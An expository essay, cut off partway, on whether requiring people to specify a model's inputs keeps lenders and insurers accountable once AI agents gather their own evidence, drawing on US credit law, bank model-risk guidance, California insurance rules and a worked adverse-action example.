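# Whether requiring human-specified inputs preserves accountability as AI systems grow more capable

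## What accountability requires, and what it means to specify a system's inputs

Banks, employers and insurers often use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, who gets an interview and what a policy costs. For a long time, people chose in advance which facts this software could consider. Someone at a bank, for example, decided that a credit model would receive an applicant's income and record of late payments, defined both, and tested the model before putting it to use. The bank could then explain fairly easily why it had turned a particular person down. This arrangement is strained now that more capable models can infer facts they weren't given, and AI agents look for their own evidence, which nobody can list before the decision. The dispute is over whether requiring people to specify a system's inputs still keeps anyone accountable under these conditions, and whether anything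 else could.

Consumer credit is a convenient example. A woman applies for a car loan, and the lender refuses her using a points-based scorecard, which turns a few fixed facts about her into a score. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) describes a credit scoring system as one that evaluates an applicant "mechanically, based on key attributes". Some years later, the lender has replaced the scorecard with an AI agent that searches for evidence about her and recommends refusal. She gets the same answer both times, but what she can find out about it and do about it may be very different.

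### Accountability as a relation

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), a survey of accountability for researchers who build systems of interacting agents, points to substantial evidence that different disciplines share no definition of the term. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrow definition that much of the writing on AI has since adopted. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

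A forum is a specific person or body, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament, a professional tribunal or sometimes a journalist. Besides imposing fines, a forum may block or amend the decision, and an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still secure redress. Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, because that possibility separates being answerable from volunteering information. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, similarly describes accountability as a forum's ability to request information, discuss it and sanction, and concludes that too much of today's AI meets none of these conditions.

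Bovens had European public officials in mind. The AI literature extends the term "actor" to the developers and users of a system, who answer for its design, use and results, but usually not to the system itself. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *No One to Blame* that nobody can sue or imprison an AI system, and that it cannot feel remorse. So in the car-loan case, the lender or people who work there answer for the refusal, not the scorecard or the agent.

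### Transparency, explainability and accuracy

Three other properties often pass for accountability, and each can exist without it.

Transparency means that outsiders can see how a system works. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, give the example of a lottery whose organisers publish everything. The program assigns each entrant a random number, and the lowest numbers win. Anyone can read the code, but a second run produces different numbers, so no entrant can confirm that the published program picked the announced winners, or rule out that an official reran it until a friend won. *Seeing without knowing* presents ten limitations of transparency as a way to understand and govern algorithms. Bovens objects that publishing information does not bring in any particular forum to scrutinise it.

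Explainability means being able to give a person an intelligible account of why a system produced its output. Suppose the lender's app shows our applicant a faithful chart of what counted against her, and the largest item is a payment wrongly recorded as missed. She has an explanation but no way to contest the error, because the app has no button for objecting, no employee has the authority to reopen the case, and no regulator looks at the charts.

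Accuracy is how often predictions come true, and a system can be accurate without anyone being accountable for how it is used. Suppose a model forecasts missed loan payments very well, and a manager starts using it to screen job applicants. The forecasts of missed payments are as good as before, but nobody has justified using them for hiring, and the rejected candidates do not know whom to ask. US bank regulators make a related point in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which says that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. Someone can also be accountable but inaccurate, such as a loan officer with poor judgement who has to defend every refusal before a tribunal.

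### Five tests

Bovens's definition describes the accountability relation but not what a particular credit decision must be like for that relation to work. Asking what each part of the definition would require in the car-loan case gives five tests.

The duty to explain achieves little if the explanation doesn't give the real basis for the decision. Kroll and colleagues observe that however transparent a rule is, people can still wonder whether anyone applied it in their own case. The first test, *true reasons*, is therefore that the reasons the lender gives must be the ones that produced the refusal. The applicant benefits most from this, because a false reason leads her to fix the wrong thing. A court also needs the true reasons, because otherwise it judges conduct that never took place.

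Accountability also requires the power to ask questions, which is useful only if there is information to examine. If the missed payment belongs to a stranger with a similar name, the applicant has to be able to discover the entry, dispute it and get the lender to decide again. This is *correction of errors*, and it benefits almost entirely the person affected. A lender can tolerate a small rate of mistaken refusals because it loses little from each one, but the applicant goes without a car.

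Judgement requires a standard, and in lending the law supplies part of it by naming grounds, such as race and sex, on which a lender may not discriminate. Accountability therefore requires *exclusion of forbidden grounds*. The regulator and the court are the main users of this requirement, because a single applicant can rarely see discrimination from her own case. Kroll and colleagues note that one can examine whether a rule discriminates only by looking across many people. The requirement is also independent of true reasons, since a lender might apply one announced rule to everybody and report it honestly even though the rule is discriminatory. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) argues that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes rather than in the code, so technical tools alone will not prevent discriminatory outcomes.

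The fourth test, *review before use*, fits Bovens least well. He treats accountability as retrospective by nature, something that happens after the fact, and he classes most advance involvement as consultation or control. He does allow that officials anticipate later scrutiny and adjust to it. The better argument for including the test comes from Kroll and colleagues, who want work done before a system's launch to guarantee that review afterwards can function at all. They call their baseline procedural regularity, and it has four parts:

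- the decision-maker used the same rule for every decision;
- it had fully specified the rule, and reliably recorded it, before it knew whom the rule would affect;
- anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision;
- no interested party controls any random element.

The second part matters most here because without it, a lender could write the rule to refuse a particular applicant and still pass every later check. Banks already have a similar practice. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, validation (an assessment of whether a model performs as expected, and of its limits) generally comes before first use, and experts with enough independence and standing to force changes should challenge the model throughout its life. This directly helps those experts and the bank supervisors who rely on their reviews. Applicants also benefit, without knowing it, when a review keeps a faulty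 model from being used on them. Review before use is probably better described as a condition that makes accountability workable than as part of its definition.

Last, accountability requires *a responsible person*, either a human being or a company, to bear the consequences. Bovens describes the problem of many hands, where so many people work on a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Forums can treat the whole organisation as the actor, hold whoever is at the top responsible, or try to measure each individual's share. AI increases the number of parties involved. *LAAF* (2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability in applications built on large language models, distinguishes the company that trained the model, whoever adapted it, the developer of the application, the organisation that deploys it and the professional who reads the output. A court that wants to order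 compensation needs one of these parties to be responsible for the refusal.

The same review identifies five dimensions of accountability: disclosure and justification, oversight, organisational governance, moral and professional responsibility, and enforcement and redress. These overlap considerably with the five tests above. The main differences are that the tests follow a single decision about a single person and treat forbidden grounds separately, as credit law does. The tests cover enforcement only by identifying the person who would face it.

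Forums want different information and apply different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A system can therefore satisfy one forum and fail another. A regulator with excellent statistics on a lender's refusals may be satisfied while our applicant still doesn't know why the lender refused her.

### Models, inputs and agents

The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic, and their guidance doesn't cover generative and agentic AI, which they consider too new and fast-changing. A wider definition is more useful for comparing the two car-loan refusals. Under it, a model is any program, including a large language model, that turns information about a case into a prediction, a score or a recommendation.

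An input is a defined piece of information that a model receives about a case, such as income or months since a missed payment. To define the second of these, somebody has to decide what counts as a missed payment, which record to take it from and how far back to look. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, uses a broader term, "input data", for data "provided to or directly acquired by" a system, on which the system bases an output. That term covers a web page that an agent happens to find as well as an income figure, but the web page is not an input in the narrower sense because nobody defined it.

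An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing searches, tools and actions as it goes. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes such systems as capable of planning and of taking autonomous actions that affect the real world. Political scientists use "agent" for someone who acts on behalf of a principal, as a minister does for parliament, and Kun uses it for whoever answers to a forum. Below, "agent" always means software, and "actor" means whoever answers for it.

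### Four degrees of specification

Human-specified inputs are inputs that people chose, defined and approved before anyone used the system. In practice, people may decide much less in advance.

| Degree | What people fix in advance | In the car-loan case | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted list | Every input, by name and definition | Income, total debt and months since a missed payment, and nothing else | How much each input counts, if the model learns this from data |
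| Forbidden list | What the system may not use | Anything except race, sex and the other prohibited grounds | Every fact not on the list, including ones nobody thought of |
| Approved source, open content | Where the information may come from | Whatever appears in twelve months of her bank statements | Which entries matter and what they reveal about her |
| No advance specification | The task | Whatever the agent decides to look for | Sources and contents alike |

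Strictly speaking, people specify a system's inputs only when they list what it may use. A list of forbidden inputs leaves the system free to use anything else. US credit law broadly follows this second approach. Under *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender may generally consider any information it obtains, so long as it does not use the information to discriminate on a prohibited basis.

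An American lender can operate under a forbidden list in law and still run a scorecard with a short permitted list of its own. The law and the system can therefore differ in how strictly they specify inputs, so it helps to examine each separately. A single decision can also mix degrees of specification, since a lender may use a credit score alone or together with additional information about the applicant. One paragraph of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, combines a rather broad permitted list (information on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances), a forbidden list (special categories of personal data, such as health) and a restriction on sources (social networks are ruled out as an external source).

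People can specify a system's inputs without specifying the rule it applies to them. On a traditional scorecard, people can see how many points each fact earns. In machine learning, the decision rule emerges from the data, sometimes in ways that no human can explain, as Kroll and colleagues write. A bank may know exactly which twenty facts went into such a model but have only a rough idea of what the model does with them.

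### The argument for requiring specified inputs

With these terms in place, the case for a requirement can be put as five premises.

1. Nobody is accountable for an automated decision about a person unless the decision passes the five tests.
2. When people specify a system's inputs in advance, its decisions can pass all five.
3. They go on passing as models become more capable.
4. When a system gathers its own evidence, its decisions fail at least one of the tests.
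5. Nothing else makes good that failure: not records of the evidence, limits on sources, human review, outcome testing (judging a system by the pattern of its decisions across people) or liability.

The conclusion is that a requirement of human-specified inputs preserves accountability, and that without one accountability is lost.

Those two claims rest on different premises. The second and third premises support the claim that the requirement works, while the first, fourth and fifth support the claim that nothing else does. Someone who rejects only the third would conclude that the requirement is failing and has no replacement. Someone who rejects only the fifth would see specified inputs as one good method among several.

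The second premise is worded "can pass" because a list of inputs gives a court something to examine but does not create the court, or the applicant's right to go there. The fourth needs only one failed test, but which test fails matters a great deal because the benefits fall so unevenly. Substitutes might defeat the fifth premise in combination, for example if a record of the evidence restored true reasons and a liability rule restored the responsible person. The premises cover only the two ends of the table, full specification and free search. A forbidden list, or an approved source with open content, is neither, and the argument as it stands does not settle how to classify them.

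## How regulators control what a model may consider

US credit law forbids certain inputs, while California's car insurance law allows only those on a permitted list. Bank regulators let the bank choose its inputs but expect it to document and test whatever it chooses. An AI agent that gathers its own evidence can operate under a list of forbidden inputs but could hardly operate under California's permitted list. The bank regulators' guidance has not covered such agents since April 2026.

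### Forbidding inputs

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first banned credit discrimination only on the basis of sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and barred lenders from penalising people for using their rights under consumer credit law. The Act applies to banks, car makers' finance arms and shops that sell furniture on instalments, whether a clerk, a scorecard or an AI agent makes the decision.

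The CFPB's rules restrict both what lenders may ask and how they may use the information they have. For most loans, a lender may not ask about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgages are the main exception, because regulators use the answers to look for discrimination. A statistically sound scorecard may use age, as long as being 62 or older doesn't count against the applicant. A lender may not rely on statistics about which groups are likely to have children. It also may not consider whether the phone book lists a number in the applicant's name, because household phones were usually listed under the husband's name.

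The phone book rule bans a proxy, an otherwise permitted input that stands in for a forbidden one. Banning proxies by name catches only those someone has already thought of, which becomes a serious limitation with more capable models.

Of the five tests, a forbidden list mainly helps with the exclusion of forbidden grounds. A reviewer can open the scorecard used to refuse our car-loan applicant and confirm that race isn't among its inputs. The list doesn't require the lender to explain the refusal, which falls under a separate duty to give reasons, or require anyone to test the scorecard before use. Compliance is also harder to check when the inputs aren't fixed. An agent searching the web may come across the applicant's photograph or a church newsletter that mentions her. The lender then has to show that the agent didn't use that information, which is much harder than showing that a scorecard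 never had it. Federal rules on a separate question, whether unequal results alone can break the law, changed in 2026.

### Permitting only named inputs

In November 1988, California voters passed Proposition 103, which requires insurers to base car insurance premiums on three factors, in decreasing order of importance: the driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience. The state's insurance commissioner may add factors by regulation if they have a substantial relationship to the risk of loss. Using any criterion without approval counts as unfair discrimination.

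The commissioner's additional factors include vehicle type, marital status, a student's academic standing and the pattern of claims in the area where the driver keeps the car. The commissioner removed gender from the list with effect from 2019. Credit history isn't on the list, so Californian insurers can't use it to price car insurance, although insurers in most other states do. It is excluded because no commissioner has approved it, and nobody had to prove that credit scores discriminate. Under a list of forbidden inputs, insurers can use an input until someone makes the case against it.

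The list holds up fairly well against new technology for the same reason. In many states, insurers can offer a discount to drivers who install an app that records how hard they brake. In California, an insurer may use a tracking device to verify mileage, but not to score how someone drives.

Proposition 103 also restricts how much each input can count, which a list of permitted inputs alone would not do. Roughly, the regulations require the insurer to calculate how much each factor changes premiums on average across its customers, and the three mandatory factors must rank in the prescribed order of importance, ahead of the optional ones. Suppose an insurer's data show that neighbourhood predicts claims better than years of experience does. The insurer must then reduce the effect of neighbourhood, or increase the effect of experience, until the order holds. Its premiums will track risk less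 closely, a trade-off the voters chose when they fixed the order.

This technique does more for accountability than a forbidden list. It excludes every input that nobody approved, including the forbidden grounds. An outside forum reviews rates before use, because insurers need the commissioner's approval before charging them, and consumer groups can intervene in the proceedings. The technique also helps a little with correcting errors, since a driver who knows that her premium depends on annual mileage knows which figure to check.

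A list of approved factors also requires a regulator who can say in advance which facts matter. That is plausible for car insurance, where a few facts predict much of a driver's risk, but adding a factor takes a formal rulemaking even when the evidence for it is strong. If a Californian insurer let an AI agent look up any fact about a driver, the insurer would break the law as soon as an unapproved fact affected her premium. US consumer credit has no equivalent list.

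### Documenting and testing every input

Model risk management is a bank's practice of documenting, independently testing, approving and monitoring its models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out the standard version in April 2011, in guidance that bankers usually call SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The third federal bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017. The agencies replaced it in 2026 with shorter, looser guidance that keeps the same basic method.

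The bank begins with an inventory of the models it uses or is building. SR 11-7 suggested that each entry list the type and source of the model's inputs and name the people responsible for developing and validating the model. In the 2026 version, the Federal Reserve says only that an effective inventory has enough information for the bank to understand the risks of its models.

Development then starts from a statement of purpose. The scorecard's purpose might be to predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind within two years. The statement guides the choice of data and tests, and reviewers later judge the model against it. If the marketing department wants to use the same scorecard to decide who receives credit card offers, that is a new use, and sound practice is to consider further analysis first.

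Developers also have to justify their data and variables. SR 11-7 expected them to show that the data suited the model, and to identify, justify and document any data that stood in for something they couldn't get. For a variable such as months since a missed payment, developers would record which credit bureau supplies the figure, whether a payment five days late counts as missed, and what value to give someone who has never missed one. They would check the scorecard on borrowers whose records they hadn't used to build it (out-of-sample testing) and on loans from a different period (out-of-time testing). The 2026 guidance mentions both tests, along with a critical assessment of data quality and relevance. In it, the agencies acknowledge that the developer's judgement influences the choice of inputs and that the whole process involves subjectivity.

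A second group then validates the model. Under SR 11-7, validators were generally people who hadn't built the model, didn't use it and had no stake in the result. They assess whether the design makes sense, including the selection of data, and compare the model's predictions with what borrowers later did. As another standard check, they change one input and hold the others constant. If our applicant's last missed payment had been seven months ago instead of six, her score should stay the same or rise slightly, so a sharp drop would reveal a problem.

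The Federal Reserve allows a bank to use a model before validating it in some cases, such as when there is an urgent business need. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected inside the bank, and consider controls such as restricting the model's use. A bank also needs to validate models it buys from vendors, even though a vendor may not share the code and data.

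The scorecard then needs approval, which banks mostly handle under their own policies. Typically, the manager whose department will use the scorecard submits its documentation and the validators' report to a committee or a senior risk officer, who may reject the scorecard or approve it with conditions, such as a maximum loan size.

The last step, monitoring, continues for as long as the bank uses the model. Lenders commonly check whether current applicants still resemble those in the development data, using a measure called the population stability index:

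$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the share of people who fell into band $i$ of some input when the bank developed the model, and $a_i$ is the share who fall into it now. Suppose that 60% of people in the development data had no recent missed payment, 30% had one and 10% had several, and that the shares among this year's applicants are 45%, 30% and 25%. The index is about 0.18. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is stable and a value above 0.25 is a major shift, so the bank would probably investigate. The index is meaningful only if "missed payment" has the same definition in both periods.

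### Who signs for the inputs, and who benefits

People sign for a model's inputs by signing the documents that describe them; neither version of the guidance requires a separate signature on a list of inputs. The developer signs the model documentation, which includes a section on data. The validator signs the report that assesses the developer's choices, and whoever approves the model accepts both documents. Under SR 11-7, the inventory could then show who did what. The Federal Reserve still recommends identifying the individuals responsible for each key activity, from development to monitoring.

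This partly solves the problem of many hands. If a regulator asks why the scorecard treats a payment five days late as missed, the bank can find the person who decided that and the person who checked it. But these people answer to the bank. The applicant never learns their names, and a court would order the bank, rather than them, to pay her.

Model risk management therefore helps a great deal with review before use, and somewhat with making a person responsible. It also indirectly supports giving true reasons, since a bank that has documented its inputs can more easily say which ones lowered a score. It helps much less with correcting errors. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and the main concern is the bank's own losses. If a stranger's missed payment ends up in our applicant's file, the scorecard can work exactly as validated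 and still get her case wrong.

Forbidden grounds aren't a central concern of the guidance either. The OCC did have a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models, with an appendix covering both compliance and the bank's safety and soundness. The OCC rescinded that bulletin in April 2026 together with SR 11-7, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

### Stable inputs as a presupposition

Neither version of the bank regulators' guidance names an input that a credit model must use or may not use. A bank could give a model two thousand inputs, or have an algorithm pick forty of them, and still follow the guidance if it documented and tested the result. SR 11-7 even allowed inputs that were qualitative or based on expert judgement, provided the output was a number.

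The method requires stable inputs that someone can describe. A validator can change one input and hold the others fixed only if every applicant has the same set of inputs. If an agent reads one applicant's employer's website and another applicant's court records, the validator has no common set of inputs to test and no column of figures to compare with last year's.

The validator could still test the agent as a whole by running it on a thousand past applications and comparing its recommendations with what the borrowers did. The method already includes this kind of test, which doesn't require a list of inputs. It would be hard to do well because an agent searching today might find a notice of the bankruptcy it is supposed to predict. Even if the validator prevented that, the test would show how often the agent was right, but not whether it had good reasons for its recommendations. So some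 of model risk management could be applied to an agent, but not the parts that examine each input, because they require a list of inputs.

American bank regulation is weaker evidence for requiring human-specified inputs than it first appears, because regulators got specified inputs largely as a by-product of asking for models that someone could test.

### The change of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC issued through Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it still covers the lender's old scorecard but not the agent that replaced it. If the agent uses a scorecard as one of its tools, the guidance presumably covers the scorecard but not the agent's searching and weighing of evidence.

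The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model, which Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, reads as an attempt to reduce the number of systems subject to the guidance. The definition now excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A scorecard whose points come from a statistical analysis of past loans still counts as a model, but a rule that refuses everyone below a certain income might not. An agent that writes a paragraph recommending refusal would arguably fall outside the definition even without the express exclusion, because it may never produce a quantitative estimate.

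The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, whereas SR 11-7 stated no monetary threshold (Management Solutions, 2026). Fewer than a hundred of the more than four thousand US banks are that large, but they hold most of the industry's assets. The guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models. Credit unions have their own regulator. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, has recommended that this regulator broaden its model risk guidance to cover more of the models credit unions use. Our applicant may have applied to neither a bank nor a credit union, since many car loans come from manufacturers' finance companies, which usually aren't banks.

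The agencies also stated that non-compliance with the guidance will not result in supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly narrower, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not. The difference is probably small in practice, because a footnote to the joint text preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds an unvalidated scorecard can't object merely because it departs from the guidance, but she can object if it has led the bank to lend recklessly.

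SR 11-7 was also formally only guidance, but banks had good reason to treat it as more than advice, so this change may still matter. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* recounts that the GAO found SR 11-7 to be in effect a rule. The article criticizes the agencies for removing this framework without replacing it and leaving bankers to work out the concerns about agentic AI for themselves.

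In the same footnote that excludes agents, the Federal Reserve explains that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. A second opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, takes this to mean that existing expectations still apply. That seems right, since a bank that lets an agent refuse car loans still has to manage the risk and comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But banks no longer have shared guidance on how to manage that risk, including keeping an inventory, justifying the data and validating independently. Two banks could adopt very different controls for the same agent, and an examiner would have no common standard for judging whether either had done too little.

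### What has followed for agents

In April the agencies also promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information, which is a formal invitation to comment, on banks' use of AI, including agents. It does not seem to have appeared. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned, and there was no sign of it by early December. (The agencies did issue a request on AI and machine learning in March 2021, as ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021) reported, but that is a different document and predates lending agents.)

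By June, examiners were raising AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Banking Exchange's *US banking regulators step up scrutiny of AI adoption* describes reviews of data access, governance and reliance on outside technology companies. It lists model risk management among the frameworks examiners use, which is slightly inconsistent if the system under review is an agent that the model risk guidance excludes.

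In November the OCC went further on its own and published a framework to help its examiners evaluate "super intelligence". Following an executive order, the OCC (2026) uses this term for the technologies previously called artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions and is mainly meant for generative and agentic systems. It ties the strength of controls to what could go wrong and how much authority the system has, so a simple agent that can start transactions could need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

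The OCC's framework includes weaker versions of several of the missing steps. Morrison Foerster's client summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explains that a bank may document an agent's purpose and permitted data and systems before deployment. The bank may also keep a complete inventory, name an accountable owner for each use, and require approval at important stages. This comes closest to specifying an agent's inputs in advance, but the bank would be approving only the sources, not their content.

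The OCC's framework is worded permissively, with "may" throughout. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no supervisory expectations, and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The framework also comes from only one agency, and banks supervised by the FDIC or the Federal Reserve have other examiners.

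State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the agencies' umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The following week, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) described state attorneys general urging Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

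### Canada and the United Kingdom

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority draws the boundary differently. Since May 2024, it has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The statement's definition of a model resembles the American one, except that the output may be qualitative, so a written recommendation to refuse a loan could count. The statement neither mentions nor excludes agents, and its wording probably covers an agent that assesses borrowers.

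SS1/23 also says a bank must give overall responsibility for model risk management to a senior manager, whom the regulator can fine or ban from the industry. That manager answers for the whole framework but won't have approved each input. Still, an outside forum knows whom to hold accountable, which the American guidance doesn't guarantee.

Canada's equivalent is Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI). The revised version takes effect in May 2027 and will cover all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, whatever their size, although OSFI expects less of small institutions than of large ones. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning, so an agent that turns information about an applicant into a recommendation would be hard to exclude. OSFI's *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*,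 a bulletin on technology, cyber security and operational resilience, also warns that agents challenge existing risk management frameworks, and it links its recommended practices to OSFI's guidelines on technology, operational and third-party risk.

Including agents in the definition of a model leaves open how a bank should comply. Under E-23, institutions should trace a model's data and show that the data suit its purpose, and SS1/23 sets similar expectations. A Canadian bank whose agent finds different evidence for every applicant can't do this once in advance for all applicants. It would have to confine the agent to sources the bank can vouch for, or record what the agent finds in each case and assess the evidence afterwards.

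## Giving people the reasons for a refusal

A US lender must send an adverse action notice when it refuses credit or worsens its terms. Our car-loan applicant sees this notice but never sees the validator's report or the bank's inventory of models. Specified inputs ought to help her most in the notice, but choosing which ones to name is difficult, even when the scorecard has only four inputs.

### What the lender has to disclose

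Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the CFPB's Regulation B, which implements it, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, it has another 30 days to answer. The lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that her score was too low.

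The official commentary on the rule, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. If the age of the car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

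The lender doesn't have to tell a rejected applicant how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". With a traditional scorecard, she can usually guess whether her figure was too high or too low. But if the lender uses a machine-learned model and the notice gives "number of credit cards" as a reason, she may have too many or too few, and the lender doesn't have to tell her which.

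The commentary on Regulation B has separate instructions for scorecards and for "judgmental" systems, such as a loan officer reading a file. If a lender refuses an applicant because of her score, it may cite only factors that the scorecard scored. If a loan officer refuses her, the reasons must come from what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. A lender that uses both methods must take its reasons from the stage she failed, or from both stages if her score was borderline and the officer then turned her down. The regulation treats every system except a statistically sound scoring system as judgmental, so an AI agent would presumably count as judgmental too, even though the commentary assumes that a person makes the decision.

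The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires separate disclosures, which depend on where the information came from. If the lender relied on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file, it must identify the company that supplied the report, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute what it contains. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The lender must still give its principal reasons for the refusal. For example, if it refused the applicant over unpaid debts, it has to name the debts and can't merely say that it obtained her credit file.

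Applicants have weaker rights over information from sources other than consumer reporting agencies. *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains that a lender must also notify an applicant when it refuses credit because of what another third party said about, for example, her character or way of living. She may then ask in writing for the nature of the information, but she may not be able to use the FCRA's procedure for disputing a consumer report. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) says that a refused borrower's rights over rental history likewise depend on how the lender got the record. If an AI agent finds a former landlord's complaint on a website, the applicant could have fewer rights than if a screening company had reported it.

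### What the notice is for

Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. The Senate report, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, argued that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. The committee also expected refused applicants to learn where their credit was deficient, for instance that they had recently changed jobs or already owed too much. It wanted applicants to be able to correct wrong or incomplete information that a lender had acted on, and it hoped for more competition among lenders.

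The deterrent works only if somebody might catch a false reason. The applicant can't catch one alone, because she sees the notice but not the calculation. Lenders must keep consumer application records for 25 months after notifying the applicant, so an examiner or a court can compare the notice with the file. The applicant can also sue, and a court may award her punitive damages of up to $10,000 on top of any actual loss.

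Courts have enforced the duty over fairly small differences in wording. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), a lender refused a man a car loan and gave the reason on its form as "credit references are insufficient". The federal appeals court held that this was too vague and misleading to satisfy the Act. The lender was concerned about his short credit history, but the phrase suggested that he had listed too few references.

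A factor's name alone can be enough to help someone correct a mistake. If the notice includes "payment history" and our applicant has never missed a payment, she has good reason to order her credit file, where she would find the stranger's missed payment. She can do this without knowing how many points it took off her score. But she does need the lender to list payment history among its reasons, which can depend on a choice that the rule leaves to the lender.

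### Two sets of reasons from one scorecard

Suppose the lender's scorecard has four factors and a passing score of 505. The applicant gets 150 points for payment history, 120 for her debt-to-income ratio, 110 for length of credit history and 40 for time at her current address. Her total is 420, so the lender refuses her.

All four factors contributed to that total, so the lender can't identify the principal reasons from the arithmetic alone. It needs to compare her points with other applicants'. The CFPB's commentary describes two ways to do this and accepts any other method with substantially similar results. The lender may compare her with applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants. Either way, it identifies the factors on which she fell furthest below the group's average.

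| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 150 | 190 | 40 | 165 | 15 |
| Debt-to-income | 120 | 150 | 30 | 152 | 32 |
| Length of credit | 110 | 125 | 15 | 128 | 18 |
| Address | 40 | 45 | 5 | 41 | 1 |
| Total | 420 | 510 | 90 | 486 | 66 |

If the lender gives two reasons, comparing her with people who barely passed produces payment history and debt-to-income, while comparing her with all applicants produces debt-to-income and length of credit. Both notices are lawful and accurately report factors that the scorecard scored. They differ because many applicants have poor payment records, so hers looks fairly ordinary among everyone who applied but unusual among people who got a loan.

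This matters a great deal if the missed payment is a stranger's. Suppose that removing it would raise her payment history from 150 to 235 points, giving her exactly 505 and the loan. After the first notice, she would probably check her payment record and find the error. After the second, she would pay down debt and wait for her credit history to lengthen. (She would still learn that the lender had used her credit file, so she might find the error anyway.)

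Neither notice shows her how to get approved. If she matched the payment history and debt-to-income ratio of the people who just passed, she would gain 70 points and reach 490, which still isn't enough. If she matched the average of all applicants on the two factors in the second notice, she would reach 470.

A lender could avoid this conflict by listing all four factors, but it would then be calling a one-point shortfall on address a principal reason. Listing every factor isn't possible with hundreds of inputs. The commentary forbids leaving out any principal reason, but it accepts both methods, so payment history can be a principal reason at one lender and not at another with an identical scorecard.

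So specified inputs give the lender a short list of possible reasons and a common scale for comparing the applicant with other people, though they don't determine a single set of true reasons. Both methods depend on that scale, which the lender loses if an agent gathers different evidence for each applicant.

### A complex model with the same inputs

Now suppose the lender keeps the same four inputs but replaces the scorecard with a machine-learning model that predicts the chance of default. The inputs are as well specified as before, but the effect of one can now depend on another, so the lender can no longer read off separate points for each input.

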